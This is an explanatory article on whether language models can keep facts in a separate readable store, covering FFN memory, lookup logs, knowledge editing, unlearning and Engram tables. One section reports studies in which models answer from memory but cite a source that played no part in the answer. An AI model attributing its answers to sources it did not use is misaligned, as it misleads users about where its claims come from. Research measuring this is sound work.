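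Each address in this table is a readable token, but the contents are still vectors. A token is also a poor address for a fact. If "Shelley" is one token, the model looks up the same vectors whether the text is about Mary or her husband Percy, so attention has to supply the first name before the model can give the right birth year.

To see how the memory is organised, the researchers grouped tokens by which FFN units they activated. In the first layer of a 1-billion-parameter model, they found clusters of punctuation marks, personal names and places. Similar tokens activate similar units, so an engineer can tell roughly what a unit responds to but not which facts it holds.

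They also multiplied the output of all the FFNs by a factor between 0.5 and 1 and reran a set of benchmarks. They report that weakening the memory hurt recall more than reasoning. The table gives the scores for six of the benchmarks, along with the score expected from guessing.

| Task | Their category | Full strength | Half strength | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | Recall | 36.1 | 10.9 | near 0 |
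| School science (ARC-Easy) | Recall | 51.6 | 31.7 | 25 |
| How a scene continues (HellaSwag) | Reasoning | 37.2 | 33.0 | 25 |
| Everyday physics (PIQA) | Reasoning | 70.2 | 68.0 | 50 |
| What a pronoun refers to (Winogrande) | Reasoning | 52.3 | 50.1 | 50 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | Reasoning | 62.1 | 61.3 | about 62, by always answering yes |

The last two tasks are weak evidence, because the model had almost no ability to lose. LAMBADA is also an odd test of recall, since its designers picked passages whose last word people can guess only after reading the whole passage. The other three tasks support the claim. The model lost three-quarters of its advantage over guessing in school science, a third in continuing scenes and a tenth in everyday physics. These results are evidence about what the FFNs do on average, but they wouldn't help anyone explain a particular wrong answer.

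The design also makes the model worse at predicting text. With 737 million parameters and the same training, MemoryLLM had a perplexity of 22.1 on web pages, compared with 19.7 for an ordinary model. A variant called Flex-MemoryLLM nearly closes the gap at 1 billion parameters by moving three-eighths of the FFN weights into a module that reads the hidden state, like an ordinary FFN. An FFN therefore seems to be useful partly because it has access to context, which also makes it hard to interpret.

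### Labelling recall in the written answer

*Disentangling Memory and Reasoning* (Jin et al.) used GPT-4o to produce the training data for its labels. GPT-4o solved each problem in steps, labelled each step as memory or reasoning, and rewrote the memory steps as factual questions. A second copy of GPT-4o answered those questions, and its answers went back into the solution. In a problem about whether mixed martial arts comes entirely from the games in the Roman Colosseum, the memory steps give the history of each, and the reasoning then compares them.

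Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on such solutions, scored 82.3% on a test of common sense. It scored 79.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels during training, and 78.3% without labels. Correct labels therefore help a little, but most of the model's accuracy doesn't depend on them.

They then had GPT-4o mini check whether the fine-tuned model's labels matched the content of its steps. On the three benchmarks, it accepted 89–94% of the memory labels and 71–78% of the reasoning labels, so more than a fifth of the steps labeled as reasoning apparently weren't reasoning. Prompting the original model to label its steps did nearly as well in most cases, with 83–93% of memory labels and 62–74% of reasoning labels accepted.

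GPT-4o also judged the causes of the model's wrong answers, and attributed 78–98% of them to reasoning, depending on the benchmark. The researchers conclude that the model has the knowledge but uses it badly. In their example, the model failed to choose "bank" when asked where a revolving door also serves as a security measure. They call this a reasoning error, but the model may have lacked the fact that banks use revolving doors for security. Giving it that fact and asking again would have shown whether the error came from missing knowledge or from reasoning.

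GPT-4o isn't an entirely neutral judge either. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) had it grade 50 answers that were supposed to match a supplied text. Its agreement with a human grader was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.90 between two people. It sometimes rejected answers that matched the text but contradicted its own knowledge.

Feldman and colleagues found almost the opposite with Co-LMLM, where 44 of 45 errors were failures to retrieve the answer. Much of the difference comes from the questions, since theirs were about single facts and required hardly any reasoning. Their method was also more direct, because they could read the log of lookups. The labels in a written answer show only how the model presents its steps, and the model may have reached its answer before writing any of them.

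### Did the model use the source?

A source can support an answer without having produced it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation correct if the source supports the statement and faithful if the model also used that source. A model post-rationalises when it answers from memory and then finds a passage that agrees, so its citation is correct but unfaithful. To look for this, the researchers took statements that Command R+ had written and added them to unrelated documents. The model cited those documents in 116 of 936 cases.

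Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, and planted only four words. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When four words from its answer were added to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary. The citation switched in this way for 9–15% of citations on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions and 3% on questions about web pages. Three versions of the model that other teams trained to search by rewarding correct answers did no better.

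The citation in this example was clearly unreliable, but the answer may still have come from the article about Ledger. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test where an answer comes from by changing a fact in the retrieved passages and asking again. For example, they might change a date from 1797 to 1827 everywhere it appears, including the titles. The model is using the passages if it answers 1827 and its memory if it still answers 1797.

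Across six models, 1.2–15.7% of the answers came from memory. The rate rose with size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 1.2% at 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% at 14 billion, and was highest in Llama 3.1 8B, at 15.7%. The four larger models attached a citation to 89–100% of their answers from memory, about as often as to answers from the passages. The rate also depended on how far the false date was from the true one. Moving the date by 2–5 years instead of 18–40 reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's rate from 8.2% to 4.6%, while moving it by more than a century raised the rate to 16.3%. Some of the resistance to the passages therefore comes from the model detecting an error. In about a quarter of all cases, the 14-billion-parameter model gave both dates and disputed the source. The researchers counted such an answer as using the passages if it reported the false date.

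Standard citation-checking software did no better than chance at identifying whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the passages. Abbas and colleagues think this is inevitable, because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That is a good argument about ordinary use, but it doesn't explain their result. They had removed the original date from every passage, so the passages contradicted the answers from memory, and a better checker should have detected the contradiction.

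"Using" a source also has more than one reasonable definition. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) removes one piece of information, asks the question four more times and counts how often the original answer comes back. A model may know that Mary Shelley was born in 1797 and also have a passage that gives the date. If the passage is removed, the model still answers 1797, so by this definition the passage had no influence. If the passage is changed to say 1827, the model may answer 1827, which by another definition counts as using it. The same model can give both results because, when its memory and the passage agree, either is enough to produce the answer.

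### When the text and the weights disagree

How often a model follows a text that contradicts its memory depends heavily on the situation. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five models on 450 PopQA questions, such as who directed a film. Each question came with a sentence giving a false answer. In one version, the model saw only the sentence and the question. In another, it had already answered from memory earlier in the conversation. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, it was told to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

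| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

The models didn't always have a correct memory to override. Without any document, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly and the others 40–52%. The models were less likely to give up famous facts. After committing to an answer, Claude switched to the false one for 95% of the most obscure subjects and 72% of the most famous.

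Sun and colleagues found that instructions were much less effective. They told GPT-5.2 to ignore the supplied passage and answer from its own knowledge. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with what it knew, 33.7% when the passage gave a plausible contradictory answer, and 71.8% when the contradictory answer was implausible. Their passages were longer than Jeripity Venkata's single sentences, and many came from real disagreements between sources, so they were probably harder to dismiss.

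Small changes in wording can affect a model's answer as much as the evidence it is given. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, told 31 models false capitals, such as London for Poland, and then asked for the real ones. Larger models tended to rely more on memory, but rephrasing the question could change how often a model did so by up to 95 percentage points. In Pythia 2.8B, inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%. In some other model families, the same text made false answers less common. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and context isn't a stable property of a model.

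An engineer couldn't see any of this by looking at a RAG system's documents. Separated models could avoid the problem, because a core that doesn't store the fact has no competing answer. The leakage tests suggest that LMLM and Co-LMLM only partly achieve this. Their lookup records should therefore be most reliable for rare or invented facts, which the weights are unlikely to contain, and least reliable for famous ones.

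### Tracing the computation in an ordinary model

Lindsey and colleagues instead look for an explanation without changing the model itself. They trained a replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku's FFNs that has 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they calculated which features influenced which others, removed the minor connections and grouped related features by hand. The resulting diagram leads from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin.

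The diagram describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the diagram's predictions on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" features made it give answers that weren't capitals. Together with the swap of Texas for California, these results are direct evidence that the intermediate step contributed to the answer.

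A lookup log doesn't give that kind of evidence. A separated model's log might show that it fetched "Texas" and then "Austin", but it wouldn't show the shortcut from Dallas to Austin that Lindsey and colleagues found alongside the two-step path. Co-LMLM might not record any lookups here, because its designers deliberately left common knowledge in the weights.

Tracing is slow and gives a satisfying account of only a minority of prompts. The replacement for the FFNs doesn't reproduce them exactly, so researchers add error terms that nobody can interpret. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them, although attention often selects the fact that the model gives. Reading a lookup log takes seconds and works for every answer that involved a lookup. The two methods could be combined, and a core that held fewer facts might be easier to trace, but that is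 untested.

### What remains unexplained without the facts

Moving facts into a store doesn't explain how the core selects what to look up. Co-LMLM's log for *Mary's Ankle* shows which facts the model fetched, but not why it never looked up the screenwriter.

The core also has to select and combine what it has fetched. In Yang's experiments, FFNs affected that selection, so an engineer could check every document in a RAG system and still miss the reason for a wrong answer. MemoryLLM makes the reason slightly easier to trace because its FFNs always produce the same output for a given token, but how the model uses that output still depends on attention.

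Even with a perfect log of what a model retrieves, it can be hard to tell a missing fact from a faulty inference. Suppose someone asks how old Mary Shelley was when *Frankenstein* came out. A model might retrieve her birth year, 1797, and the publication year, 1818, both correct, and answer 21. She was 20, because the novel appeared in January and her birthday was in August. The model may not have had the months, or it may have had them and subtracted the years anyway. An engineer could find out by adding the full dates and asking again.

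## Does a separate store make a model easier to update?

In July 2024, Keir Starmer replaced Rishi Sunak as Prime Minister of the United Kingdom. A language model that finished training before then will still name Sunak when asked who holds the office. Its developers may want to correct that answer, or to add a fact the model had no answer for, such as the date Starmer took office. They may also want to delete a fact so that the model can't produce it, perhaps because a person or a publisher has asked for its removal. After an update, the model's other answers that depend on who the Prime Minister is also have to be right.

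| Question | Before the change | Just after it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the Prime Minister? | Rishi Sunak | Keir Starmer |
| Which party does the Prime Minister lead? | Conservative | Labour |
| Who is the Prime Minister's wife? | Akshata Murty | Victoria Starmer |
| Which constituency does the Prime Minister represent? | Richmond (Yorks) | Holborn and St Pancras |
| Who leads the opposition? | Keir Starmer | Rishi Sunak |
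| Who was Prime Minister in January 2023? | Rishi Sunak | Rishi Sunak |

A model that already knows Starmer's party, wife and constituency could work out those answers from the first row. The new leader of the opposition is a separate fact that someone has to supply. The last row must stay the same, so deleting everything about Sunak's time in office would be a mistake.

Plain RAG already handles many updates without retraining. An engineer adds a news article to the document collection, and the model can use it immediately. But the old answer stays in the weights, and models sometimes give it instead of the one in the supplied text, especially for famous subjects. To improve on RAG, a separate store therefore has to do more than avoid retraining.

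### What further training does to other knowledge

Training an ordinary model on new text can damage the knowledge it already stores, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) measured this damage in models with 1.3 billion parameters in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. They rewrote 1,000 trivia questions as statements and trained the models on one fact at a time, using many paraphrases of each. They then tested the models on Natural Questions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions. Scores fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, by 71% with LoRA, which saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added to them, and by 11% with their own method, sparse memory finetuning.

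Their method needs a model with a learned memory table. In the middle of the network, a lookup into a million slots replaces one FFN, and each token reads 32 slots in each of four parallel searches. Training every slot that a new fact reads still causes forgetting, because some of those slots also help with grammar and other general tasks. The researchers therefore train only the slots that the new fact uses unusually heavily. They rank slots with TF-IDF, a formula from document search:

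$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{|B|+1}{b_i+1}.$$

Here $c(i)$ counts how often the current batch reads slot $i$. $|B|$ is the number of background batches of ordinary text (1,000 in the experiments), and $b_i$ is how many of those batches read the slot. If every background batch reads a slot, the logarithm is zero and the slot goes to the bottom of the ranking. If none does, the logarithm is about 6.9. For single facts, training changed only the 500 highest-ranked slots at each step.

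The difference is smaller than the percentages suggest. The ordinary model initially scored only about 0.14 out of 1 on Natural Questions, so a small drop in score was a large percentage loss. The methods also used different optimisers, the procedures that turn errors into changes to the weights. When Lin and colleagues trained LoRA with the simpler optimiser that suited their own method, the LoRA setting that learned best still scored 0.09 on Natural Questions, a loss of about a third. But it also learned less, scoring 0.58 on the new facts, while the sparse method scored above 0.7. The sparse method balanced learning and forgetting better, even when all the methods used the same optimiser.

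A later reimplementation had more modest results. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, added memory layers to an already trained model with half a billion parameters, then trained it further on medical exam questions. Its score rose by 2.5 percentage points, and its performance on two tests of forgetting stayed within about one point of the original. The model learned more with LoRA or full fine-tuning, but it also forgot more. Lin and colleagues' model had its memory layer from the start of training, which may be why it learned new material more easily.

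Neither version lets anyone edit the table directly to replace Sunak with Starmer. Lin and colleagues looked for the slots that a question shares with all the paraphrases of the fact behind it, and typically found 100 to 500. In their examples, training 25 to 100 slots was enough to teach the model the answer. But those slots hold only numbers, so a correction still takes training. They say that RAG is the natural solution for facts at present, and are more interested in teaching models from experience in areas like coding, where it is hard to know what to retrieve.

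### Editing a fact without changing what depends on it

Weight-editing methods such as ROME change a chosen fact directly. In 2023, two research teams tested whether such edits carry over to related facts. Cohen and colleagues built a test of these "ripple effects" from about 5,000 edits, with questions about what each edit should change and what it should leave the same. Zhong and colleagues built MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions that take several steps to answer. For example, after an edit changes who the British Prime Minister is, the model is asked who the Prime Minister is married to. Edited models usually gave the new answer when asked about the edited fact, but often failed questions that depended on it.

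Both teams got better results when they left the model's weights unchanged. Cohen and colleagues put the new fact in the prompt. Zhong and colleagues kept a list of edits outside the model and had the model answer long questions one step at a time, checking each step against the list. These results were early signs that a separate store can help a model work out what follows from a new fact.

One likely reason for the failures is that models learn shortcuts, like the one from Dallas to Austin. A model that has read many newspaper reports may connect "the Prime Minister's wife" straight to Akshata Murty. Editing the Prime Minister's name wouldn't change that connection.

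Repeated edits cause a different problem. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made edits one after another to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using MEMIT (a successor to ROME) and AlphaEdit (a newer method designed to protect existing knowledge). By 2,000 edits with either method, the edits no longer worked reliably and the model had become much worse at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. But the model worked well after 10,000 edits if the researchers applied them all at once.

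To apply edits together, an editing method looks for the change $\Delta$ to a weight matrix $W_0$ that minimises

$$\lambda_1\,\lVert (W_0+\Delta)K - V\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\,\lVert (W_0+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\rVert^2.$$

$K$ contains the internal patterns that identify the edited subjects, and $V$ contains the outputs that would produce the new answers. $K_0$ and $V_0$ are the corresponding patterns and outputs for knowledge that should stay the same. The first term measures how badly the edits fail, and the second measures how much they disturb the knowledge that should stay the same. Both terms start from the original weights.

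Existing sequential methods add each new correction to weights that earlier edits have already changed. Liu and colleagues calculate a limit on how far the weights can drift. This limit grows in proportion to the number of edits for methods that ignore earlier edits, such as MEMIT, and logarithmically for methods that take them into account, such as AlphaEdit. Their own method keeps a running summary of earlier edits. After each new edit, it uses the summary to calculate the weights that making all the edits in a single batch would have produced. The match is exact apart from rounding errors, and the summary doesn't grow with the number of edits.

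Other work also suggests that this kind of collapse is avoidable. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) traces it to edits that distort the most important directions in the weight matrices, and filters out the parts of each edit that do so. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) identifies a normalisation step that several durable methods share, and removing it made performance collapse immediately. The examples in *HiEdit* (2026) include correct answers after 20,000 edits.

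Even if the weights stay stable, an edit may not carry over to related facts. A model can name the new Prime Minister correctly but still give the previous one's wife when asked who the Prime Minister is married to. An editor could change each dependent fact separately, but many of those edits would concern the same subject, which causes other problems. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) presents a method for making many edits to one subject. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method's overall score was 67.3% after 20 consecutive edits and 59.2% after 40.

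### A model can learn a fact and fail to produce it

An updated model may give the wrong answer because it didn't learn the new fact or because it can't retrieve it. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) separated these two possibilities by training two copies of a small model on invented countries and capitals. One copy first saw 1,000 facts only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." The other saw the same facts in five forms, including a question and "Capital of A: B." Both copies then had identical training on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements.

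| Prompt for a new fact | Statements only | Five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Both copies had learned the new capitals, but the first could hardly produce them unless the prompt resembled the training sentence. Making the second stage four times as long didn't help. The advantage of the copy with five forms didn't come from practising the facts themselves, since earlier training on currencies worked nearly as well. Even training on wrong capitals raised accuracy on the second prompt from 0% to 64%.

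The prompt that scored 97.7% differs only by a dash from one of the five forms, so the result is less impressive than it looks. Accuracy stayed low on "X's capital is", which resembled none of the five. The experience therefore transferred to new facts much better than to unfamiliar wording.

Jang and colleagues traced the difference to the hidden state just before the answer. When they took this state from a prompt that worked and inserted it into one that had scored 0%, accuracy rose to 96.3%, which showed that the fact was already in the weights. A single question is therefore a poor test of an update, and a worse test of a deletion, since a model that no longer answers one question may still answer another. The experiments used artificial facts and models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Large commercial models are trained on many more ways of asking, so they probably have less trouble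 with wording.

### Putting the new knowledge in a second model

A developer can add knowledge without changing the main model by training a second model to hold it. In *MeMo*, Quek, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a language model to turn a set of documents into questions and answers, some of which combine facts from several documents. They then train a memory model with 14 billion parameters on these pairs. When a user asks a question, a frozen "executive" model breaks it into smaller ones, puts them to the memory model in ordinary language, and works out an answer from the replies without ever seeing the documents.

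MeMo works particularly well for long texts. On questions about books and film scripts, it answered 53.6% correctly with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the executive model, compared with 26.6% for the best retrieval method. With the weaker Qwen2.5 32B, the scores were 26.9% and 21.4%. On a benchmark of difficult research questions, MeMo and the best retrieval method scored about the same with Gemini, and retrieval scored slightly higher with Qwen.

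Updating the memory is harder, because the memory model is an ordinary language model with facts spread through its weights. Quek and colleagues split the books and scripts into two groups and treated the second as new material. They could retrain the memory on everything, or train a second memory on the new material and merge the two sets of weights. Merging used a third less computation but lowered accuracy considerably.

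| Method | Accuracy with Qwen2.5 32B | Accuracy with Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| MeMo, retrained on everything | 26.9% | 53.6% |
| MeMo, two merged memories | 15.8% | 34.5% |
| Best retrieval method | 21.4% | 26.6% |

In tests by Quek and colleagues, the merged memory beat every retrieval method with Gemini, but two retrieval methods did better with Qwen. They nonetheless write that the merged memory still beats all of the retrieval methods. They calculate that merging would use 5.5 times less computation than repeated retraining after ten batches of documents, but they tested accuracy with only two batches.

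The test also covers only additions, since the two groups contained different books and their memories wouldn't be expected to conflict. Merging a memory trained on news from 2023 with one trained on news from late 2024 would be a harder test, because they would give different answers about who is Prime Minister and the merging procedure doesn't use dates to choose between them. The team told VentureBeat that generating a full set of questions and answers took about 240 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, and training the memory took about 180 more. They recommend RAG when knowledge changes quickly or users need exact sources.

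### Writing a fact into a readable store

In the writable part of *Mixture-of-Memories*, every entry is a question with its answer. When a user asks something, the system finds the best-matching stored question, and a small classifier estimates how likely the stored answer is to be right. If the estimate is high enough, the system copies the answer word for word. Otherwise the rest of the model answers as usual.

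To test updates, the researchers chose 200 questions that the system got wrong and wrote the correct answers into an empty store. Accuracy on these questions rose from 0.5% to 99.5% with Mistral 7B as the underlying model and to 100% with Llama 3.1 8B. They also checked 200 questions per model that the system had already answered correctly. Only one of those 400 answers became wrong after the update, when the system gave "May 11, 2018" instead of 2017 as the release year of *Call Me by Your Name*.

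These results show that the store works when the user repeats a stored question exactly. The researchers didn't test rewordings, so it's unclear whether an entry for "Who is the Prime Minister?" would help someone who asks "Who runs Britain now?" A bigger problem is that changing one fact can change the answers to other questions. "Who is the Prime Minister's wife?" shares most of its words with the stored question. If the classifier accepted the match, the system would wrongly answer "Keir Starmer". If it rejected the match, the frozen model would probably give the outdated answer, "Akshata Murty". An editor would have to write a separate entry for every question whose answer has changed.

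The system starts answering after 45 milliseconds, compared with 135 for RAG, and its average score across five benchmarks was higher with both models. It had an advantage in those scores, though, because its store contained questions and answers from the benchmarks' own training data, while RAG searched Wikipedia. With Mistral, RAG still scored higher on HotpotQA, where questions combine facts from different articles, by 29.8 to 23.0. The researchers also warn that a larger store would make wrong matches more likely.

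*KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) stores facts as a subject, a relation and an object, as LMLM does, but it starts with an existing database, YAGO, which has 109 million facts, and fine-tunes an existing language model to use it. The training text consists of about 37,000 paragraphs that GPT-5 mini wrote from database entries, with a lookup before each fact. As in LMLM, the training loss excludes the returned values. Unlike LMLM, the model can't request a relation that the database lacks, because the relation in a lookup must be one of 99 special markers. But adding a new relation takes further training.

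Their test of corrections is the most useful so far. They gave each of 400 entities all the facts of another entity of the same type, so Paris might get London's population and area. They then asked 1,072 questions about the altered facts. The comparison system, a form of RAG, had the same altered facts in its prompt. Both systems used a model with 4 billion parameters.

| System | All questions | Least popular quarter of entities | Most popular quarter |
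|---|---|---|---|
| KARLA | 96.1% | 97.3% | 95.6% |
| RAG with the database facts | 87.3% | 89.1% | 77.8% |

KARLA needed no training on the new facts, whereas LoRA took hundreds of steps to approach acceptable accuracy. KARLA's advantage over RAG was largest for famous entities, which would include a prime minister and for which the model's own memory is strongest. This is direct evidence that a trained lookup can make corrections more reliable than putting the same facts in the prompt. Crespin and colleagues acknowledge that RAG's overall score depends on how they worded the prompt, and a larger model might also do better.

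The change of Prime Minister would be harder to handle than these questions. The database must keep Sunak as a former holder of the office. When several objects fit a lookup, KARLA picks one at random, so if the database listed both men without distinguishing them, it would return Sunak about half the time. KARLA also returns a short description with each name. If Sunak's description still read "Prime Minister since 2022", correcting the main entry would not keep the old fact out of the text. Leaving out descriptions isn't a good solution, since KARLA's scores on PopQA fell by 13 to 23 points without them.

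A database of small facts does have an advantage when changing one fact changes the answers to other questions. For example, Victoria Starmer is listed as Keir Starmer's wife, which stays true whoever is in office. To find the Prime Minister's wife, a model could look up the Prime Minister and then that person's wife, so an editor would have to change only the first entry. However, Crespin and colleagues leave questions that require several lookups to future work. Their test changes the facts listed under each entity and asks only about those facts.

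### Deleting what one document taught

Deletion is where a separate store has the clearest advantage over RAG, as the tests of LMLM and Co-LMLM with invented authors suggest.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, try to make deletion possible without an external store. Each FFN in their model has 500 hidden units that every document uses and a pool of 8,000 "sink" units. Each document switches on only 100 sink units, which a random-number generator picks using the document's title. The idea comes from the same team's *Memorization Sinks* (2025), which separated memorised text from general abilities but couldn't show what each source had contributed.

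Training separates facts specific to one document from facts that appear in many, without labels to distinguish them. Every document updates the shared units, so training on other documents keeps disturbing what those units have learned about a rare fact. The document's own sinks face much less interference and learn the fact first. Once they predict it correctly, the shared units have little left to learn from it. Facts that appear in many documents stay in the shared units because training keeps reinforcing them there.

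The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, treating each as a separate source. When they switched off an article's sinks, the model lost most facts that appeared only in that article and kept facts that other articles also contained. The results were close to those of a model retrained without the article. Methods that adjust the weights of a finished model damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates. In another test, the researchers removed the Harry Potter books. After ordinary unlearning, an attack brought the books back within ten training steps, but the same attack failed against their model.

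Switching off the sinks leaves their weights in place, so anyone with the model could switch them on again. The researchers suggest that developers can make a deletion permanent by setting those weights to zero. But with the published settings, each sink serves about 75,000 articles, and every permanent deletion removes 1.25% of the remaining sinks. After 55 deletions, half would be gone. The method therefore seems practical for many deletions only if the developer keeps control of the model and blocks the sinks whenever the model is used.

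The model also needs the right sinks switched on before it answers. In the Wikipedia tests, the researchers supplied the right article or, after a deletion, the most similar remaining one. A deployed system would need a search step to choose, and that step could make mistakes, like any other retrieval.

This approach suits a publisher's request to remove a book. It wouldn't help with the change of Prime Minister, because thousands of articles mention that Sunak held the office, so the fact would be in the shared units. Adding new facts would still require training.

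### Keeping a store consistent

Correcting a readable store is easy only if the fact is in one place. Co-LMLM's store has a separate entry for every passage that its annotator marked as a fact. A great many entries would have "Rishi Sunak" as their value, and the model reads only the best match, so if an engineer missed one entry, the model could still give the old answer. Feldman and colleagues link each entry to its source document, which makes the cleanup easier. When an article changes, an engineer can run the annotator and the model on the new version and replace the article's entries. Articles that nobody has revised would keep their old entries.

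RAG collections also contain old documents, but a retrieved passage often includes a date or other context that helps the model determine whether it is current. A store that returns only "Rishi Sunak" lacks this context. Co-LMLM's search might still pick the right entry, because each entry's vector reflects the text before it, but its ability to distinguish current from former office-holders is untested. Storing start and end dates with each fact would be more reliable, provided that the model also learned to query them.

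A failed lookup also matters more after an update, because the model's weights may still hold the old fact. If a model doesn't find the entry for the new Prime Minister, it may well name the old one, whereas it may have no answer in its weights for an obscure film. Designs like LMLM reduce the leakage of facts into the weights but don't eliminate it. KARLA falls back on its weights whenever a lookup fails, but it records the failure, so a reader can at least see that the answer didn't come from the database.

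Finally, the core will eventually need updating, and this can make the store unusable. How serious this is depends on how the core searches the store.

| Design | What the search uses | What happens when the core changes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | Text, usually with a separate search model | The index still works |
| MeMo | Questions in ordinary language | The memory still works |
| KARLA | Names and relation markers | The database still works, but a new core must learn to make lookups |
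| Co-LMLM | The core's hidden state | The stored vectors may no longer match the queries |
| Mixture-of-Memories | The core's hidden state and shared words | The vectors and the classifier would need rebuilding |

MeMo benefits most from this independence. Replacing Qwen with Gemini doubled its accuracy on books and film scripts without any change to the memory. If engineers replaced Co-LMLM's core, they would have to rebuild its index by running the new core over the whole annotated collection, about 3 billion tokens for Wikipedia and another 90 billion for the web pages. This would take far less compute than training the model again, but plain RAG doesn't require it.

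## Is it cheaper to grow a memory than to grow the whole model?

An index needs rebuilding only occasionally, but an ordinary model passes every token through all its weights, so making it larger adds computation for every token. Finding Mary Shelley's birth year doesn't require the population of Peru, so a model that reads only a few entries from a large store could avoid much of that computation.

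Researchers have tested this idea in two ways. Some keep the total number of parameters fixed and move some of them from the network into a memory, which shows whether they are more useful there. Others leave the network unchanged and enlarge only the memory, which shows whether a model's knowledge can grow without a larger network. The first test can't replace the second, because a model might benefit from a small memory but gain nothing from a larger one.

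### Why an unread parameter costs little

The Engram lookup tables in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* contain about 196 billion numbers, but the model reads just 48 rows of 256 numbers for each token, or about 12,000 in all. Doubling the number of rows would double the storage without changing how much the model reads per token.

Most large models already save computation in a similar way. In a mixture of experts (MoE), each layer has many alternative FFNs, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The parameters that process a token are its active parameters, and their number largely determines how much computation the token needs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters outside its tables but uses at most 16 billion of them per token. A memory therefore has to outperform additional experts, which also add little computation while idle, and this is much harder than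 outperforming a dense model, in which every weight is active.

Lample and colleagues made large learned memories practical in 2019 with product-key memory, the search by half-keys that ExplicitLM later used. A 12-layer model with such a memory beat a 24-layer model without one and ran about twice as fast. *Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oguz and colleagues, 2025) enlarged the memory to 128 billion parameters. Its models outperformed dense models that used more than twice the computation, and MoE models with the same computation and number of parameters. The gains were largest on factual questions. Lin and colleagues' sparse memory finetuning updates the slots of this type of layer.

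In all these designs the hidden state determines the address, so the model can't start fetching rows until it reaches the memory layer. This makes it awkward to keep the table in slower, cheaper storage. Engram avoids the problem by computing the address from the text alone.

### How Engram finds a row

Suppose the text so far ends in "by Mary Shelley", and that each word is one token. An Engram module, as Cheng and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University designed it, then takes four steps:

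1. It gives variants of the same token a common number, so that "Shelley", "shelley" and "Shelley" with a space in front all count as one. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. It takes the last two tokens ("Mary Shelley") and the last three ("by Mary Shelley").
3. It turns each sequence into a row number using a hash function, which is a fixed arithmetic formula. There are about 10 billion possible pairs, far too many to have a row each, so unrelated sequences sometimes share one. The module therefore uses eight hash functions for each length, each with its own table. Two sequences that collide in one table are unlikely to collide in all the others.
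4. It joins the 16 rows into a single vector, $e$.

Unlike MemoryLLM, Engram therefore has different addresses for Mary and Percy Shelley. But it responds only to the exact wording of the last few tokens. Mary Shelley's name never appears in the opening *Frankenstein* question, so the model can't read her rows unless it first writes her name.

The retrieved vector is the same in every context and may contain leftovers from a collision. Engram therefore compares it with the hidden state $h$ and scales it by a gate, $\alpha$:

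$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h)\cdot \mathrm{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = \alpha\, W_V e.$$

Here $\mathrm{norm}$ rescales a vector to a standard size, $d$ is the length of the hidden state, and $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1. If the retrieved vector doesn't fit the context, $\alpha$ is close to 0 and the lookup has almost no effect. Cheng and colleagues found large values of $\alpha$ at the ends of names and stock phrases, such as "Alexander the Great", "the Milky Way" and "By the way". The original module also blends the outputs of neighbouring tokens, but this helped so little that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash omits it.

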